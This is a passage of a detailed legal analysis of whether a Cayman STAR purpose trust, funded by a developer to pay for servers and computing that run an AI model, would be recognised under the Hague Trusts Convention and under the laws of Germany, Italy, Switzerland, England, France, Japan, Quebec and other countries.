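| The trust's aims and where the trustee is to fulfil them | Running a model on servers in Germany and England | Germany, mainly |

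Spain wanted judges to try fixed factors in a set order. The common-law delegations unanimously opposed this, and the compromise lists factors in rough order of importance but still lets a judge weigh everything together. Under either approach, Cayman law would most likely govern the example trust. The trust would then be valid despite the lawyer's mistake.

Different facts could change the result. Suppose the deed named no place of administration and the trustee spent $6 million of its cash on more German servers. Germany would then have $13 million of the $20 million fund and most of the computing, and only $2 million would remain in the Cayman Islands. A judge could decide that German law was closest, even with a Cayman trustee. It is unclear whether purchases made after the trust began should count, because the negotiators could not settle when to assess the factors. If the developer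 had instead appointed a London trustee and designated London as the place of administration, English law would be the obvious candidate.

In either case, the Convention would not apply under Article 5, because German law has no trusts and English law lacks this category of trust. A court in England would have to use its older common-law rules, and would probably apply the English law named in the deed. If the trust failed, the trustee would normally hold for the developer whatever it had received, and the developer's creditors could then pursue up to $20 million.

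Von Overbeck expected Article 5 to apply rarely because Article 7 gives judges much discretion, and he thought they would tend to find the closest connection with a country whose law provides for trusts. He may be right, but a creditor would contest that finding. When the delegates discussed implied choices under Article 6, some objected to always favoring the trust's validity, since one side in a lawsuit may want the trust to fail. The developer can avoid this dispute by stating that Cayman law governs and, as a precaution, designating the Cayman Islands as the place of administration.

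### What the governing law controls and how it can change

Under Article 8, the governing law decides the trust's validity, interpretation, effects and administration. The article gives ten examples, which cover matters such as how the trustee is appointed, whether it may sell assets or mortgage the servers, how it may invest the $8 million, when it must account for its actions and how long the trust may last.

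The examples include the relationship between trustees and beneficiaries but do not mention enforcers. The omission should not matter, because the list is not exhaustive and an enforcer's rights fit naturally within the trust's effects and administration. The negotiators left open whether the trust must satisfy its governing law's rules on form as well as Article 3's requirement of written evidence, so a cautious settlor will meet both.

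Under Article 9, a different law can govern a separable part of the trust, particularly its administration. For example, a Cayman trust with a trustee working in Jersey might choose Jersey law for administration. According to von Overbeck, a choice of law is void even for a single part if that law lacks the relevant category of trust. That part then falls under either the law of closest connection or the law governing the trust's validity. A clause putting the administration of the German servers under German law would therefore achieve nothing, and might give a creditor an extra argument. The trustee can still sign ordinary hosting and maintenance contracts under German law, since those are separate from the trust.

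The governing law can also change during the trust's life. Under Article 10, the law that governs the trust's validity determines whether this is possible, so for a Cayman trust, Cayman law would determine whether the trustee could switch to Jersey law. A power to change the governing law is useful in a trust that may outlast the statute it was made under. The trustee would first have to check the new law's conditions. A STAR trust whose deed did not provide for an enforcer and a replacement could be valid under Cayman law but become invalid on switching to Jersey law.

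### Which countries have joined

The HCCH status table listed 14 parties to the Convention in June 2026. Ten are European: the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Italy, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Malta, Cyprus, Monaco, Liechtenstein and San Marino. The other four are Australia, Canada, China and Panama. China is a party only for Hong Kong, the Netherlands only for its European territory, and Canada only for the nine provinces other than Quebec. The United States signed in 1988 and France in 1991, but neither has ratified, so the Convention does not bind their courts. Some places outside the Convention have similar rules in their own legislation, including Belgium, the Czech Republic, Romania and Quebec.

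The United Kingdom has extended the Convention to many of its territories. The Dutch government, which keeps the treaty's official records, lists 13 current entries in Overheid.nl's *Convention on the law applicable to trusts and on their recognition*. They include Bermuda, the British Virgin Islands, Gibraltar, Guernsey, Jersey, the Isle of Man and the British Antarctic Territory, but not the Cayman Islands.

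This omission has limited effect because courts in countries that have joined the Convention must apply it to trusts from anywhere. An English judge must therefore apply Article 6 to a Cayman trust just as to a Jersey one. A Cayman judge has no duty to apply the Convention and uses the islands' own trust legislation instead.

Some civil-law delegations were willing to recognise trusts from a limited group of known legal systems, but not from every country. They also thought that a restriction would encourage common-law countries to join. The common-law delegations all wanted the Convention to apply generally, and the conference agreed by a three-fifths majority. It then unanimously allowed a reservation, now Article 21, under which a country can limit the chapter on recognition to trusts whose validity is governed by the law of a country that is party to the Convention.

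The June 2026 table lists no reservation under Article 21. Countries make such reservations when they sign or join the treaty, or when they extend it to a territory, so the risk comes mainly from future parties. For instance, if France ratified with this reservation, it could probably refuse to apply the recognition chapter to a Cayman trust, while a Bermuda or Jersey trust would still qualify. This is a small reason to prefer Bermuda or Jersey, but the Cayman statute allows more uncertainty in a trust's purposes.

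## Whether a Hague Convention country must recognise the trust

If Cayman law governs the example trust and the trust is valid under it, Article 11 of the Hague Trusts Convention requires every member country to recognise it as a trust. Later articles let a country refuse. Article 13 is the most dangerous of these for a purpose trust, because it lets a country refuse to recognise a trust whose real connections are mainly with countries that lack that category of trust. England and Switzerland have both given up the right to use Article 13, so whether a country must recognise the trust differs between members.

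Germany has not joined, so the Convention does not help with the $7 million of servers there. Suppose the trustee moves $1 million of its Cayman cash to a bank in Milan, where the Convention does apply. A supplier with an unpaid judgment against the trustee over another client's business tries to seize the account.

### What recognition gives the trustee

Under Article 11, the Italian court must at least treat the trust's property as a separate fund and let the trustee sue, be sued and appear before a notary or official as trustee. It must also protect the assets in other ways, but only if the governing law does so. The trustee's personal creditors then cannot take the assets, the assets stay out of the trustee's bankruptcy, and they can be recovered if the trustee mixes them with its own property or disposes of them in breach of trust. Cayman law gives STAR trusts these protections. *STAR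 trusts*, an article Hayton wrote in the early days of the Cayman statute, quotes the statute's rule that STAR trusts follow the law of ordinary trusts except where the statute differs. If Italy recognises the trust, the supplier's claim to the assets should therefore fail.

The delegates negotiating the treaty disagreed about whether it should spell out the effects of recognition. The Dutch government thought that a trust valid under its governing law should have its effects everywhere. Most delegates thought a judge unfamiliar with trusts would not know what those effects were. Greece wanted to remove the separate fund from the minimum effects and leave it to the governing law, but a large majority disagreed. Keeping it in the minimum helps purpose trusts, because the guarantee of a separate fund does not depend on anyone having a beneficial interest in the fund.

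The separation prevents the trustee's personal creditors from claiming the trust fund. Creditors of the trust may still be able to claim the trustee's own assets, depending on the law governing the trust. HCCH warns that some civil-law practitioners might assume the separation always protects those assets. A trustee that signs a large electricity contract for the servers may therefore be risking its own money.

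Recovery after a breach is also limited. The rights and duties of a third party who holds trust assets depend on the law selected by the local court's own rules. Lord Mance and Lord Sumption read this provision differently in *Akers*. It began as a request from the Bank for International Settlements to protect bankers from liability under foreign trust law. A Milan bank that paid out the $1 million on a dishonest trustee's instructions could therefore escape a duty that Cayman law would impose. HCCH (2021) records the complaint that the provision stops claimants from following assets to someone who knew of the breach, if the transfer took place in a civil-law country.

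Article 12 lets a trustee register an asset as trustee, or in another way that discloses the trust, unless the law of the place of registration prohibits this or is inconsistent with it. It also covers private registers with a public function, such as a company's list of shareholders. Servers and bank deposits are seldom registered, so the trustee would need Article 12 mainly if it bought a data centre or held the servers through a company. The trustee should probably register where it can, because a buyer who could have seen the entry will find it harder to claim good faith.

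### Whether the enforcer can sue abroad

Article 11 guarantees the trustee's right to sue but does not mention an enforcer. This omission matters most when the trustee is the wrongdoer, because the enforcer has no beneficial interest of its own to rely on. Civil-law courts deal mainly with the trustee. *Aspects of trust litigation in Switzerland* (2014) explains that the trustee, as legal owner, acts for the trust, and that anyone with a claim against the trust's assets must direct it to the trustee.

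The enforcer still has a reasonable argument. Article 11 lists only the minimum, and under Article 8 the governing law determines the trust's effects. The Cayman statute, which Hayton quotes, gives the enforcer remedies "on behalf of the trust", including against third parties. Article 11 also allows assets to be recovered after a breach without limiting who may recover them. But von Overbeck's report describes recovery as the beneficiary's right, and courts commonly apply their own procedural rules on who may bring a claim. No reported decision appears to settle the point.

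The safer route is to change the trustee. The Cayman statute lets a successor trustee enforce its predecessor's duties, and Article 11 of the Convention guarantees that a trustee can sue. The enforcer could have the dishonest trustee removed in the Cayman Islands, and the new trustee could then sue in Milan. But the Convention does not oblige Italy to accept the Cayman court's order, because the delegates unanimously dropped a draft article on recognising foreign decisions about trusts. A deed that let the enforcer replace the trustee without going to court would avoid this difficulty. Appointing two trustees from the start would also avoid it, since the Cayman statute lets one trustee enforce another's duties.

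### Article 13 and the trust's real connections

Article 13 was one of the concessions made in return for the free choice of law in Article 6. HCCH's 2021 paper describes it as a compromise that lets courts block settlors who use that freedom to evade local law. Under Article 13, no country has to recognise a trust whose significant elements connect it more closely with countries that do not have trusts, or do not have that category of trust. In deciding this, the court leaves aside the chosen law, the place of administration and the trustee's habitual residence, all of which a settlor can arrange at will.

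Argentina, Egypt, France, Greece and Spain had proposed a stricter rule. It would have required every member country, including those with trusts, to refuse to recognise a trust if its assets were mainly in countries without trusts, or if the settlor and the beneficiaries were nationals and residents of such countries. The British delegation objected with the example of a Frenchman who owns a successful French company, moves to England, marries an Englishwoman and leaves the shares on trust for her and their children. An English judge would have had to refuse to recognise that trust. Other delegates asked what a judge should do after refusing, and whether the trustee would then own everything for its own benefit. The five countries agreed to make refusal optional, but narrowly lost the vote, and the conference adopted the more flexible wording of Article 13.

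Von Overbeck expected mainly countries without trusts to use Article 13. But the article also refers to countries that lack the category of trust involved, so a country that has family trusts but no private purpose trusts could invoke it unless its own legislation rules this out. A 2021 HCCH table lists STAR trusts as falling within the Convention, with the caveat that traditional trust countries may still be able to refuse to recognise non-charitable purpose trusts under Article 13 or on grounds of public policy.

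The homes and nationalities of an ordinary trust's beneficiaries are among its significant elements. An AI model has no home or nationality, so the only significant elements left are the developer, the assets and the place where the trustee carries out the purpose.

| Element | Country | Does it have this category of trust? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | United States | Varies by state |
| Cash, $7m | Cayman Islands | Yes |
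| Servers, $7m, with a copy of the weights | Germany | No |
| Servers, $3m | England | Disputed |
| Cash, $1m | Italy | No |
| Computing credit, $2m | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Running the model | Mainly Germany, partly England | No in Germany, disputed in England |

Adding up the assets, which Article 13 does not require judges to do, shows how much depends on the definition of the category. If English law lacks the category, $11 million of the assets are in countries without it and $7 million are in the Cayman Islands. If the sports-ground trust in *Re Denley* is similar enough that England has the category, $8 million are in countries without it and $10 million are in countries with it. A narrow definition saved the trust when the deed chose English law by mistake, but here it works against the trustee because it makes it easier to refuse recognition under Article 13.

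The example trust is a borderline case. A judge who gave most weight to the American developer might find no closer connection with countries that lack purpose trusts, since some American states allow them, but one who looked at where the model runs would probably find such a connection. During the negotiations, some delegates feared that a bank account in a trust country would be enough to defeat Article 13, and a judge with the same worry might give the Cayman cash little weight. The trust would be in a much weaker position if the developer and its servers were German.

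The result can also change after the trust begins. An earlier draft applied the test as of when the trust was created. The delegates deleted those words without discussion, and von Overbeck thought that the time of recognition should normally count. If the trustee spent another $6 million on German servers, only $1 million would be left in the Cayman Islands. Such purchases would serve the trust's purpose, but they would also strengthen an Italian court's grounds for refusing to recognise the trust.

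### What Italy and Switzerland do with Article 13

Italian courts have seldom used their freedom to refuse recognition. Many of their cases concern "internal trusts", in which an Italian settlor puts Italian property on trust for Italian beneficiaries and the chosen law is the main foreign element. Article 13 clearly covers these trusts, but according to HCCH, Italian courts have consistently treated it as giving them a right to refuse recognition rather than a duty, and have used it only in exceptional cases of abuse. HCCH cites decisions of the courts in Chieti and Bologna from 2000 and adds that judges uphold the settlor's intention in the vast majority of cases.

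The supplier in Milan would therefore start at a disadvantage. But HCCH does not identify any of these decisions as concerning a non-charitable purpose trust, and an Italian judge could distinguish them. A family trust for Italian children at least has people who can complain about the trustee. Italy's closest domestic arrangement, a "bond of purpose" added to the Civil Code in 2006, dedicates property to an aim but ties that aim to the interests of persons or institutions. A judge might regard a trust for a model as going beyond that, or even as the kind of abuse Article 13 exists to prevent.

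Switzerland has removed the uncertainty by statute. Thévenoz (2003), in *Purpose, content and implementation of the Hague Convention on Trusts*, called Article 13 "powerful and dangerous" and urged Switzerland to rule it out when it joined. He saw no legitimate interest in refusing a trust that already complied with a country's public policy and its rules protecting heirs and creditors. He also thought legislators should decide in advance, because nobody could predict when a court would use the power. Article 149c of the *Federal Act on Private International Law* (Lawbrary) now follows this advice by applying the law that the Convention designates even when Article 13 would permit refusal. Teaching slides from the University of Zurich describe this as an explicit choice not to use the freedom to refuse.

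The trust would therefore be safer with an account in Zurich than in Milan, at least in theory. The best-known older Swiss decision, *Harrison v Schweizerische Kreditanstalt* (1971), does not settle the question, partly because it came years before Switzerland joined the Convention. An American had made a trust without choosing a governing law. Swiss law applied and had no trusts, so the Federal Tribunal converted the arrangement into a combination of contracts and gifts for third parties. A purpose trust would have no such third parties to receive the property.

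### Mandatory rules and public policy

Even where Article 13 does not allow a country to refuse recognition of a trust, Articles 15, 16 and 18 can still limit it. HCCH's 2026 Note describes all four articles as permitting refusal of trusts that "appear improper", but none of the four makes impropriety a condition.

Article 15 preserves mandatory rules from areas of law other than trusts. The court uses its own choice-of-law rules to decide which country's law governs an inheritance, for example, and then applies the rules of that law that nobody can opt out of. The article lists the protection of minors, the effects of marriage, inheritance, transfers of title and security interests, creditors in insolvency, and third parties acting in good faith, but the list is not exhaustive. Von Overbeck thought there was some truth in the remark that a hostile judge could always use Article 15 to defeat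 a trust. HCCH's 2021 paper reports a similar criticism, that the article can cancel many of the effects that Article 11 gives a trust.

The rules protecting family members hardly matter for a trust funded by a company. A founder who gave personal shares to the trust would have to consider whether a spouse or children had a protected claim to them. Claims by creditors and honest buyers are a risk in either case.

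Article 15 should not, however, allow a court to object that the trust has no beneficiary. The beneficiary principle is a rule of trust law, so the governing law displaces it. A court would also struggle to argue that its property law does not allow a fund without an owner. Germany's delegation proposed preserving local rules on property in general, but the conference rejected this because it would have contradicted the duty to recognise trusts.

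Where Article 15 prevents recognition, the court must try to give effect to the trust's objects by other means. Von Overbeck called this an appeal to goodwill more than a strict rule. *Harrison* shows what a willing court can do. For the example trust, a judge might find a contract under which the trustee owes the developer a duty to spend the money on computing for the model. That would be a poor substitute, because the developer could release the trustee from the contract, and the trust was meant to stop the developer from changing its mind. The duty to look for other means does not apply to refusals under Articles 13, 16 or 18.

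Article 16 covers a smaller group of mandatory rules, those that a country applies to international situations whatever law its choice-of-law rules select. Von Overbeck's examples include the protection of cultural heritage, public health and workers, and France asked him to add exchange controls. A country might give rules on advanced computing hardware the same status. In exceptional circumstances, a court may also apply such rules from another country closely connected to the case, unless the court's own country has opted out of this provision.

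Von Overbeck thought a country with trusts could use Article 16 to impose its rule against perpetuities on a trust governed by foreign law. That rule limits how long property can stay tied up, and a STAR trust can last for ever. A judge would have less reason to intervene if the deed set a fixed term, perhaps one long enough for people to assess whether the model kept its side of the deal.

Article 18, the public policy exception, allows a court to disregard the Convention when applying it would be "manifestly incompatible" with public policy. Because the incompatibility must be manifest, a mere difference between Cayman law and local law is not enough. Article 14 lets any country apply rules more generous to trusts than the Convention's, so a court that is free to refuse recognition may still grant it.

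### England without Article 13

The schedule to the *Recognition of Trusts Act 1987* omits Article 13 of the Convention, and Thévenoz describes the omission as deliberate. An English judge therefore cannot use Article 13 to refuse to recognise the example trust on the ground that its hardware is in countries without purpose trusts. The schedule also omits the part of Article 16 on other countries' mandatory rules. In practice, an objection that the trust has no beneficiary would have to rest on public policy.

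Hayton thinks public policy would be enough in some cases. If an English settlor puts English land into a STAR trust that either lasts for ever or serves a non-charitable purpose, it "seems clear" to him that an English court would hold the trust void. He notes that the Cayman statute did not apply to land in the Cayman Islands, which suggests that the islands' own public policy was against such trusts of local land. He thinks the result should be the same for other English property, and that the settlor could not avoid it by transferring the property to a Cayman company and then giving the trustee the company's shares.

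Hayton reaches the opposite conclusion if the settlor starts with money in a Cayman bank. He sees no problem if the settlor gives the trustee $10 million in a Cayman account, the trustee acquires a Cayman company, and the company then buys assets that happen to include English land or shares.

Under his distinction, if the developer owned the $3 million of English servers and transferred them directly to the trustee, the trust over them would fail, and the trustee would normally hold them for the developer. If the developer instead paid $3 million into the trustee's Cayman account, and the trustee's company then bought the servers, the trust would stand. Even with a direct transfer, a California developer has a better case than Hayton's English settlor, because it is not escaping the law of its own country.

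The argument is weaker for servers than for land. The Cayman statute allowed purpose trusts over other Cayman property, so the comparison with local policy supports Hayton only where the asset is land. A basic objection to purpose trusts also doesn't easily explain his two results, since in both cases a trustee ends up controlling English assets for the same purpose. The difference is that the first settlor seems to be evading English law with English property. Article 13 was written for that kind of evasion, but Parliament left it out of the Act. An English court that refused recognition on this ground would be using Article 18 to restore the omitted power.

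Purpose trusts are also hard to call manifestly incompatible with English public policy, because English law itself allows charitable trusts, the *Denley* trust and a few trusts for animals and graves. Scotland, where the same Act applies, now has its own statutory scheme for purpose trusts. Hayton's objection to perpetual trusts is stronger, because English law limits most private trusts to 125 years and its few valid purpose trusts to a much shorter period, often 21 years. No English court appears to have ruled on his argument. On balance, an English court should recognise a STAR trust with a fixed term, a definite purpose and an active enforcer, though a developer with English assets has good reason to fund the trust in cash.

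Hayton identifies another risk in the Cayman statute itself, which denies beneficiaries any enforceable right to the property without stating who does have the beneficial interest. A court could find that the interest went back to the settlor, here the developer, whose creditors could then claim it. Hayton hopes that courts will instead treat the trustee as full owner subject to its duties, which seems the better reading for a pure purpose trust. But he warns that a court might dismiss the whole trust as a sham if the settlor controls the enforcer and the trustee always does as the enforcer directs. A developer that appoints one of its own employees as enforcer would make that finding more likely.

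He is less forgiving when a STAR trust is really for people. If it is for a private group and none of them is an enforcer, he thinks the trustee should hold the property for the settlor, because people who have no rights under a trust are not its beneficiaries. A trust that paid for a model's computing and also supported named researchers should therefore make at least one of those researchers an enforcer.

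### A tax court may be freer to refuse

Article 19 preserves each country's powers in tax matters. According to von Overbeck, the negotiators feared that few countries would ratify a treaty that seemed to help people avoid tax through trusts. The effect on purpose trusts is uncertain, because a tax court often has to decide whether a trust exists before deciding who owes the tax.

In 2001, Catherine Brown asked whether Canadian tax authorities and courts would recognise a foreign purpose trust that was valid in its home jurisdiction, or whether disapproval of such trusts would be reason enough to disregard it. In a 2014 article, the Canadian tax lawyer Joel Nitikman divides the problem into two questions. The first is whether the Convention obliges the Tax Court to recognise the trust, which depends largely on Article 19. The second is whether Canada's ordinary choice-of-law rules would require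 recognition even if the Convention did not.

Article 19 could mean only that Canada may tax a trust however it likes once the trust is found to exist under the Convention. This reading fits the text well, since deciding who holds property is different from taxing it. On a broader reading, the Convention does not apply to a tax appeal, and the judge would have to decide without Article 11 whether the beneficiary principle in *Morice* defeats a trust governed by Cayman law. A Canadian developer that funded the trust and lost that argument could owe tax on the fund's income as if it had never given the money away, even though a provincial court applying the Convention would treat the same money as the trustee's separate fund.

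## Civil-law countries outside the Convention

Because Germany is outside the Convention, German law alone determines what happens to the example trust's $7 million of German servers. A German court will usually accept that the Cayman trustee owns them, but it is less likely to accept that the trustee's personal creditors cannot take them.

Civil-law systems traditionally give each person a single, indivisible patrimony, which HCCH identifies as a historical obstacle to recognising trusts. A patrimony is everything a person owns and owes, and as a rule all the assets in it are available to pay all of that person's debts. A trust breaks this rule because the trustee holds a second fund that is protected from the trustee's personal creditors. Another obstacle is the closed list of property rights. Because property rights bind people who never agreed to them, a civil code typically lets people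 create only the kinds it names, such as ownership and pledge.

A purpose trust does no better than a family trust on the first point, but it does slightly better on the second because it gives no beneficiary an unfamiliar right in the assets.

In *The civil law trust*, the Italian trust scholar Maurizio Lupoi rejects the view that trusts contradict the basic assumptions of civil law. If they did, he argues, every civil-law country ought to reject them, and not all do. He defines a trust as requiring "beneficiaries or a purpose", so he regards beneficiaries as optional. He is right that the countries differ, but a creditor in Frankfurt still needs to persuade only a German judge.

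### What courts put in the trust's place

A court in a country whose law has no trusts has to classify a foreign trust under its own law, and the classification it chooses can determine which creditors get paid.

If the court treats the trust as a contract, the trustee owns the property outright and has only a contractual duty to someone else. HCCH warns that a contract binding only its parties cannot normally protect property from the new owner's creditors, in this case the trustee's. If the court treats the trust as an agency, the developer still owns the servers and the developer's creditors can take them. A foundation would protect the servers from both the trustee's and the developer's creditors, but it usually needs a registration or state approval that a Cayman trust does not have.

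Common-law courts, in turn, have trouble classifying civil-law foundations. The Tax Court of Canada treated an Austrian private foundation as a trust in *Sommerer v The Queen*. According to commentary that HCCH quotes, the Federal Court of Appeal doubted this, because the foundation owned its property outright, as a Canadian corporation would.

### Which law a German court applies

De Barros Fritz (2021) explains in *Die kollisionsrechtliche Behandlung von trusts im Zusammenhang mit der EuErbVO* that the European Union regulations on contracts, non-contractual claims and inheritance all contain exceptions for trusts. German courts therefore use national choice-of-law rules, none of which deals with trusts specifically.

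FG Schleswig-Holstein's *Urt. vom 10.10.2024* (2024), a tax case, shows how these countries deal with trusts without the Convention. Two brothers set up a Guernsey trust in 1997, and their mother, who lived in Germany, put her money into it. She died in 2005. When one son disclosed the trust ten years later, the tax office demanded inheritance tax on his share, arguing in effect that the money had still been hers when she died.

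The court's expert said that some scholars treat a trust like a company, some like a foundation, and probably most like a contract to manage property. Under the contract view, the governing law is the one chosen in the deed, and under the company view it is the law of the place where the trustees actually run the trust. Both were Guernsey law, so the court did not have to choose between the two views, and the son won.

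Both views would lead to Cayman law for the example trust if the trustee really ran it from the Cayman Islands. If the trustee instead signed whatever an engineering team in Frankfurt sent, the company view could lead to German law, which has no trusts.

The court would have counted the money as the mother's if she had kept the power to direct its use, reclaim it or give the trustees orders. The trustees had apparently granted every request from the family, and on four occasions they recorded the decision only after paying. The judges accepted this because these were requests that the trustees were free to refuse. A developer can likewise write to its trustee about the model's apparent preferences, as long as the developer cannot compel the trustee to act on them.

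The court also said it would refuse to recognise a trust on public policy grounds only in exceptional cases, for instance if the trust's main purpose was tax evasion. It found nothing in Guernsey's trust rules that offended the core of German law. But the judges thought that only Guernsey's courts could set aside the trustees' decisions, because Guernsey law governed the trust. An enforcer who sues in Germany may well meet the same argument, although it confuses the choice of law with the choice of court.

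The case did not test the closed list of property rights, because the trust owned two British Virgin Islands companies with assets in Switzerland and nobody was trying to seize a physical object in Germany.

### German servers and the closed list

In June 1984, Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), held that the trust is incompatible with the system of German property law, according to Dehio's *Das Sondervermögen des Investmentgesetzes* (2015). The case concerned a trust over a claim, and the court converted the failed trust into a legal form that exists in German law.

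Scholars disagree about how far the objection goes. Gerrit Merkel argues that, to outsiders, a trustee of German land is simply its owner, but that the foreign trust remains valid between the settlor, the trustee and the beneficiaries. In a 2021 review of Merkel's *Die Qualifikation des englischen Trusts im deutschen internationalen Privatrecht*, Raphael de Barros Fritz replies that no trust over the land arises. He argues that the closed list protects people who deal with property in Germany, so a settlor should not be able to escape it by choosing English law. He would convert the trustee's title into ordinary German ownership and the trustee's duties into an English-law contract for the benefit of third parties. The same reasoning would apply to servers in Germany.

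De Barros Fritz's solution does not work for an AI trust, because the model is not a person and cannot be the third party. A judge would have to look for another substitute. German law allows a gift subject to a charge (*Auflage*), where the donor can demand performance even if nobody else has a right to it. It also has the dependent foundation, in which a person or institution takes assets and holds them for a lasting purpose, without creating a new legal entity. Neither arrangement reliably protects the assets from the owner's creditors.

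In Germany, a trustee can become the owner of assets, but the trust may not bind outsiders. This explains why practitioners seem to contradict each other. *U.S.-Trusts in German-American Estate Planning*, a law firm's guide, calls it settled law that assets in Germany cannot be held directly in a trust. But according to Schienke-Ohletz (2026), in *Art and Cultural Property Law 2026*, a foreign trustee can hold German works of art as their formal owner.

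BGH's *Urt. vom 20.07.2012* (2012), a decision on foreign-law contracts over things in Germany, sets out two steps for determining whether ownership has passed. The judge first interprets the contract under its own law to see whether the parties agreed to transfer ownership. The judge then applies German law to decide whether that agreement satisfies section 929 of the Civil Code, which also normally requires delivery. If the servers stay in another company's data centre, the developer can assign the trustee its right to get them back instead of delivering them.

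It is a poor shortcut for a developer to declare itself trustee of its own German servers, because the declaration transfers nothing. Under German law, the developer would probably still own the servers, and its creditors could probably still claim them.

### When creditors attach the German servers

If the developer owes the money, servers in its own data hall are exposed, because a German bailiff can seize movable objects in a debtor's custody without investigating who owns them. The trustee would then have to object under section 771 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which, according to Chambers' *Enforcement of Judgments 2025* (2025), lets a third party argue that attached property belongs to it and not to the debtor. The trustee should win if the transfer was complete and the developer kept no right to take the servers back. If the developer did keep such a right, its creditors could attach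 that right instead.

The trustee's own creditors are a bigger danger. Suppose the trustee loses a lawsuit over another client and the winner attaches the servers. Section 771 protects third parties, but here the trustee is the debtor, the enforcer owns nothing and the model cannot sue. The trustee could argue that Cayman law makes the servers a separate fund, and a judge might accept this. But a judge who followed de Barros Fritz would treat the servers as the trustee's own property, which its creditors can take.

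German law offers partial protection through the *Treuhand*, in which one person owns property and must manage it for another under a contract. If the fiduciary's creditors attach the property, courts let the person who handed it over object. The developer could try this, but courts have generally protected only property that came directly from the person objecting, so the argument might save servers that the developer transferred but not those that the trustee bought later. The argument is also dangerous because the developer would be saying that the servers are still economically its own, and its creditors could cite that against it in its bankruptcy.

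German law can protect a managed fund if a statute provides for it. Dehio compares German investment funds with American trust-based funds and finds that the German funds have every main feature of a trust, including separation from the manager's own assets. But the protection depends on regulated managers and exists for investors, so it cannot cover a Cayman trustee running an AI model.

German law also protects buyers. Under section 137 of the Civil Code, a contract cannot take away an owner's power to sell, so a buyer normally becomes the owner even if they know the sale breaches the trustee's duties. A buyer who conspires with the trustee may have to pay damages. An ordinary buyer of the German servers could therefore probably rely on *Byers* in England.

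### France

The French Civil Code has included the *fiducie* since 2007. A settlor transfers assets to a fiduciary, who keeps them separate from its own assets and acts for a definite purpose "for the benefit of one or more beneficiaries". The Convention accepts a purpose instead of a beneficiary, but the *fiducie* requires both a purpose and a beneficiary. The Code also voids a *fiducie* made as a gift to the beneficiary, restricts the role of fiduciary mainly to regulated financial firms and lawyers, and requires registration with the tax authorities. A developer could not use a *fiducie* for an AI model.

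French courts have been more generous to foreign trusts. In *Courtois v de Ganay* (1970), the Paris Court of Appeal treated an American trust as a contract and applied the American law the parties had chosen. In *Zieseniss* (1996), the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, described another American trust as an indirect gift that took effect on the settlor's death. In the insolvency of the drinks company Belvédère (2011), the same court let agents who held a claim under New York law for the benefit of lenders take part as creditors.

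None of these cases involved a purpose trust or hardware in France. An older decision, *DIAC* (1969), is more worrying for hardware. A German lender had taken ownership of a car as security, which German law allows, and the car later came to France. The Cour de cassation held that French law alone governed property rights in movables located in France, and the lender lost to a French creditor. The same rule could apply to a trustee that moved servers from Frankfurt to Paris.

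The tax code is more accommodating. Since 2011 it has defined foreign trusts to include those made to achieve a specified objective, and it requires trustees to report assets in France, so a French judge can hardly call the purpose trust unknown. But this definition was written for tax purposes and does not protect the trust's assets. If the trustee's personal creditors attached servers held in trust in Paris, the judge could protect them only by extending to a foreign trust the separation of assets that the Civil Code grants to a registered *fiducie*.

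### Japan, South Korea and mainland China

These three countries have trust statutes, so their judges do not need to treat the trust as some other legal arrangement. The statutes also deal with the procedural gap that makes Germany dangerous for the trust.

Japan's Trust Act of 2006 permits trusts without beneficiaries for up to 20 years. For the time being, the trustee of a non-charitable trust of this kind must be a public body or a company that meets minimum requirements for assets and staff. A settlor who creates the trust by contract keeps supervisory powers that the deed cannot remove, so a developer that set up a trust for its model this way would be supervising its own promise.

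The Act keeps trust property away from the trustee's personal creditors and lets the trustee itself object if they attach it. It is less certain that this protection would cover servers held on a Cayman trust. Japan's choice-of-law statute does not mention trusts. Scholars mostly treat them like contracts, which allows the settlor to choose the governing law, though the law of the asset's location still governs ownership. A Japanese judge would find a trust of 20 years or less familiar, but a perpetual STAR trust would invite the objection that it evades a limit the legislature set deliberately.

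South Korea's rewritten Trust Act, in effect since 2012, also accepts private purpose trusts and lets either the settlor or the trustee object to an attachment. A Korean settlor cannot create a private purpose trust merely by declaring itself trustee.

A trust for an AI model would probably fail under China's Trust Law of 2001. The law defines a trust as being for a beneficiary or "for specified purposes", but Article 11 voids a trust if nobody can determine its beneficiaries or the class they belong to, and the detailed rules on purposes cover only public welfare trusts. The law is also vague about ownership, since the settlor "entrusts" property to the trustee and the definition does not say that title passes.

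China's choice-of-law statute of 2010 is more liberal than Germany's rules. It lets the parties choose the law governing a trust and even the law governing property rights in movables. The developer and the trustee could therefore choose Cayman law for both the trust and the transfer of servers in Shanghai. A court could still apply Chinese mandatory rules or refuse a result that harmed the public interest, and it might be reluctant to let their choice bind a local creditor.

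### Quebec's trust without an owner

Civil law can accommodate a purpose trust without dividing ownership, as it does in Quebec. Under the Civil Code articles that HCCH quotes, the settlor transfers property from their own patrimony to a new one dedicated to a particular purpose. The trustee agrees to hold and administer this new patrimony, which is "autonomous and distinct from that of the settlor, trustee or beneficiary". None of them has a property right in it, and the trustee acts as an administrator of other people's property.

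Under this approach, neither the developer's creditors nor the trustee's can reach $7 million of servers in Montreal. Each group can reach only its own debtor's patrimony, and the servers are in neither. The judge does not have to decide who owns the servers, which is the question that causes trouble in Germany.

The Code also allows purposes that English law would reject. A private trust may exist to preserve a thing or to use property for a specific purpose, and it may last forever. Preserving a model's weights or running a model on dedicated machines arguably fits those words. Any interested person can sue to make the trustee perform, so the trust does not depend entirely on one enforcer. However, a court would have to decide who counts as an interested person when the trust is for a model.

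A Cayman trust with servers in Quebec would still be governed by Cayman law. Quebec applies the law the settlor chose and otherwise the law most closely connected with the trust, using factors much like those in the Convention. It did not copy Article 13, so on that point it is safer for such a trust than Italy.

### Belgium, the Czech Republic and Romania

HCCH says that countries which copied the Convention's rules recognise trusts in much the same way as its members do, although the copies are not identical.

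Belgium has no domestic trust, but its 2004 code on private international law covers foreign trusts for a beneficiary or for a definite purpose. Under the code, the settlor's choice of law fails only if everything else significant about the trust is in a country without trusts. The choice in the example trust clearly stands because the trustee and account are in Cayman, although the trust is a borderline case under Article 13 of the Convention.

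The Czech Republic modelled its trust fund on Quebec's, and nobody owns the assets in either system. But a private Czech fund must generally serve a particular person or that person's memory, or make investments for profit. This limit could affect foreign trusts, because Czech law recognises them if they have the basic features it requires. A court could decide that a separate fund is enough, or that a private trust for a non-person lacks a required feature.

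Romania followed France and requires a beneficiary for its *fiducia*. Its choice-of-law rules resemble the Convention's, so a Romanian judge should start from the settlor's choice of Cayman law, but Romanian law has no purpose trust to compare the result with.

### The Gulf states

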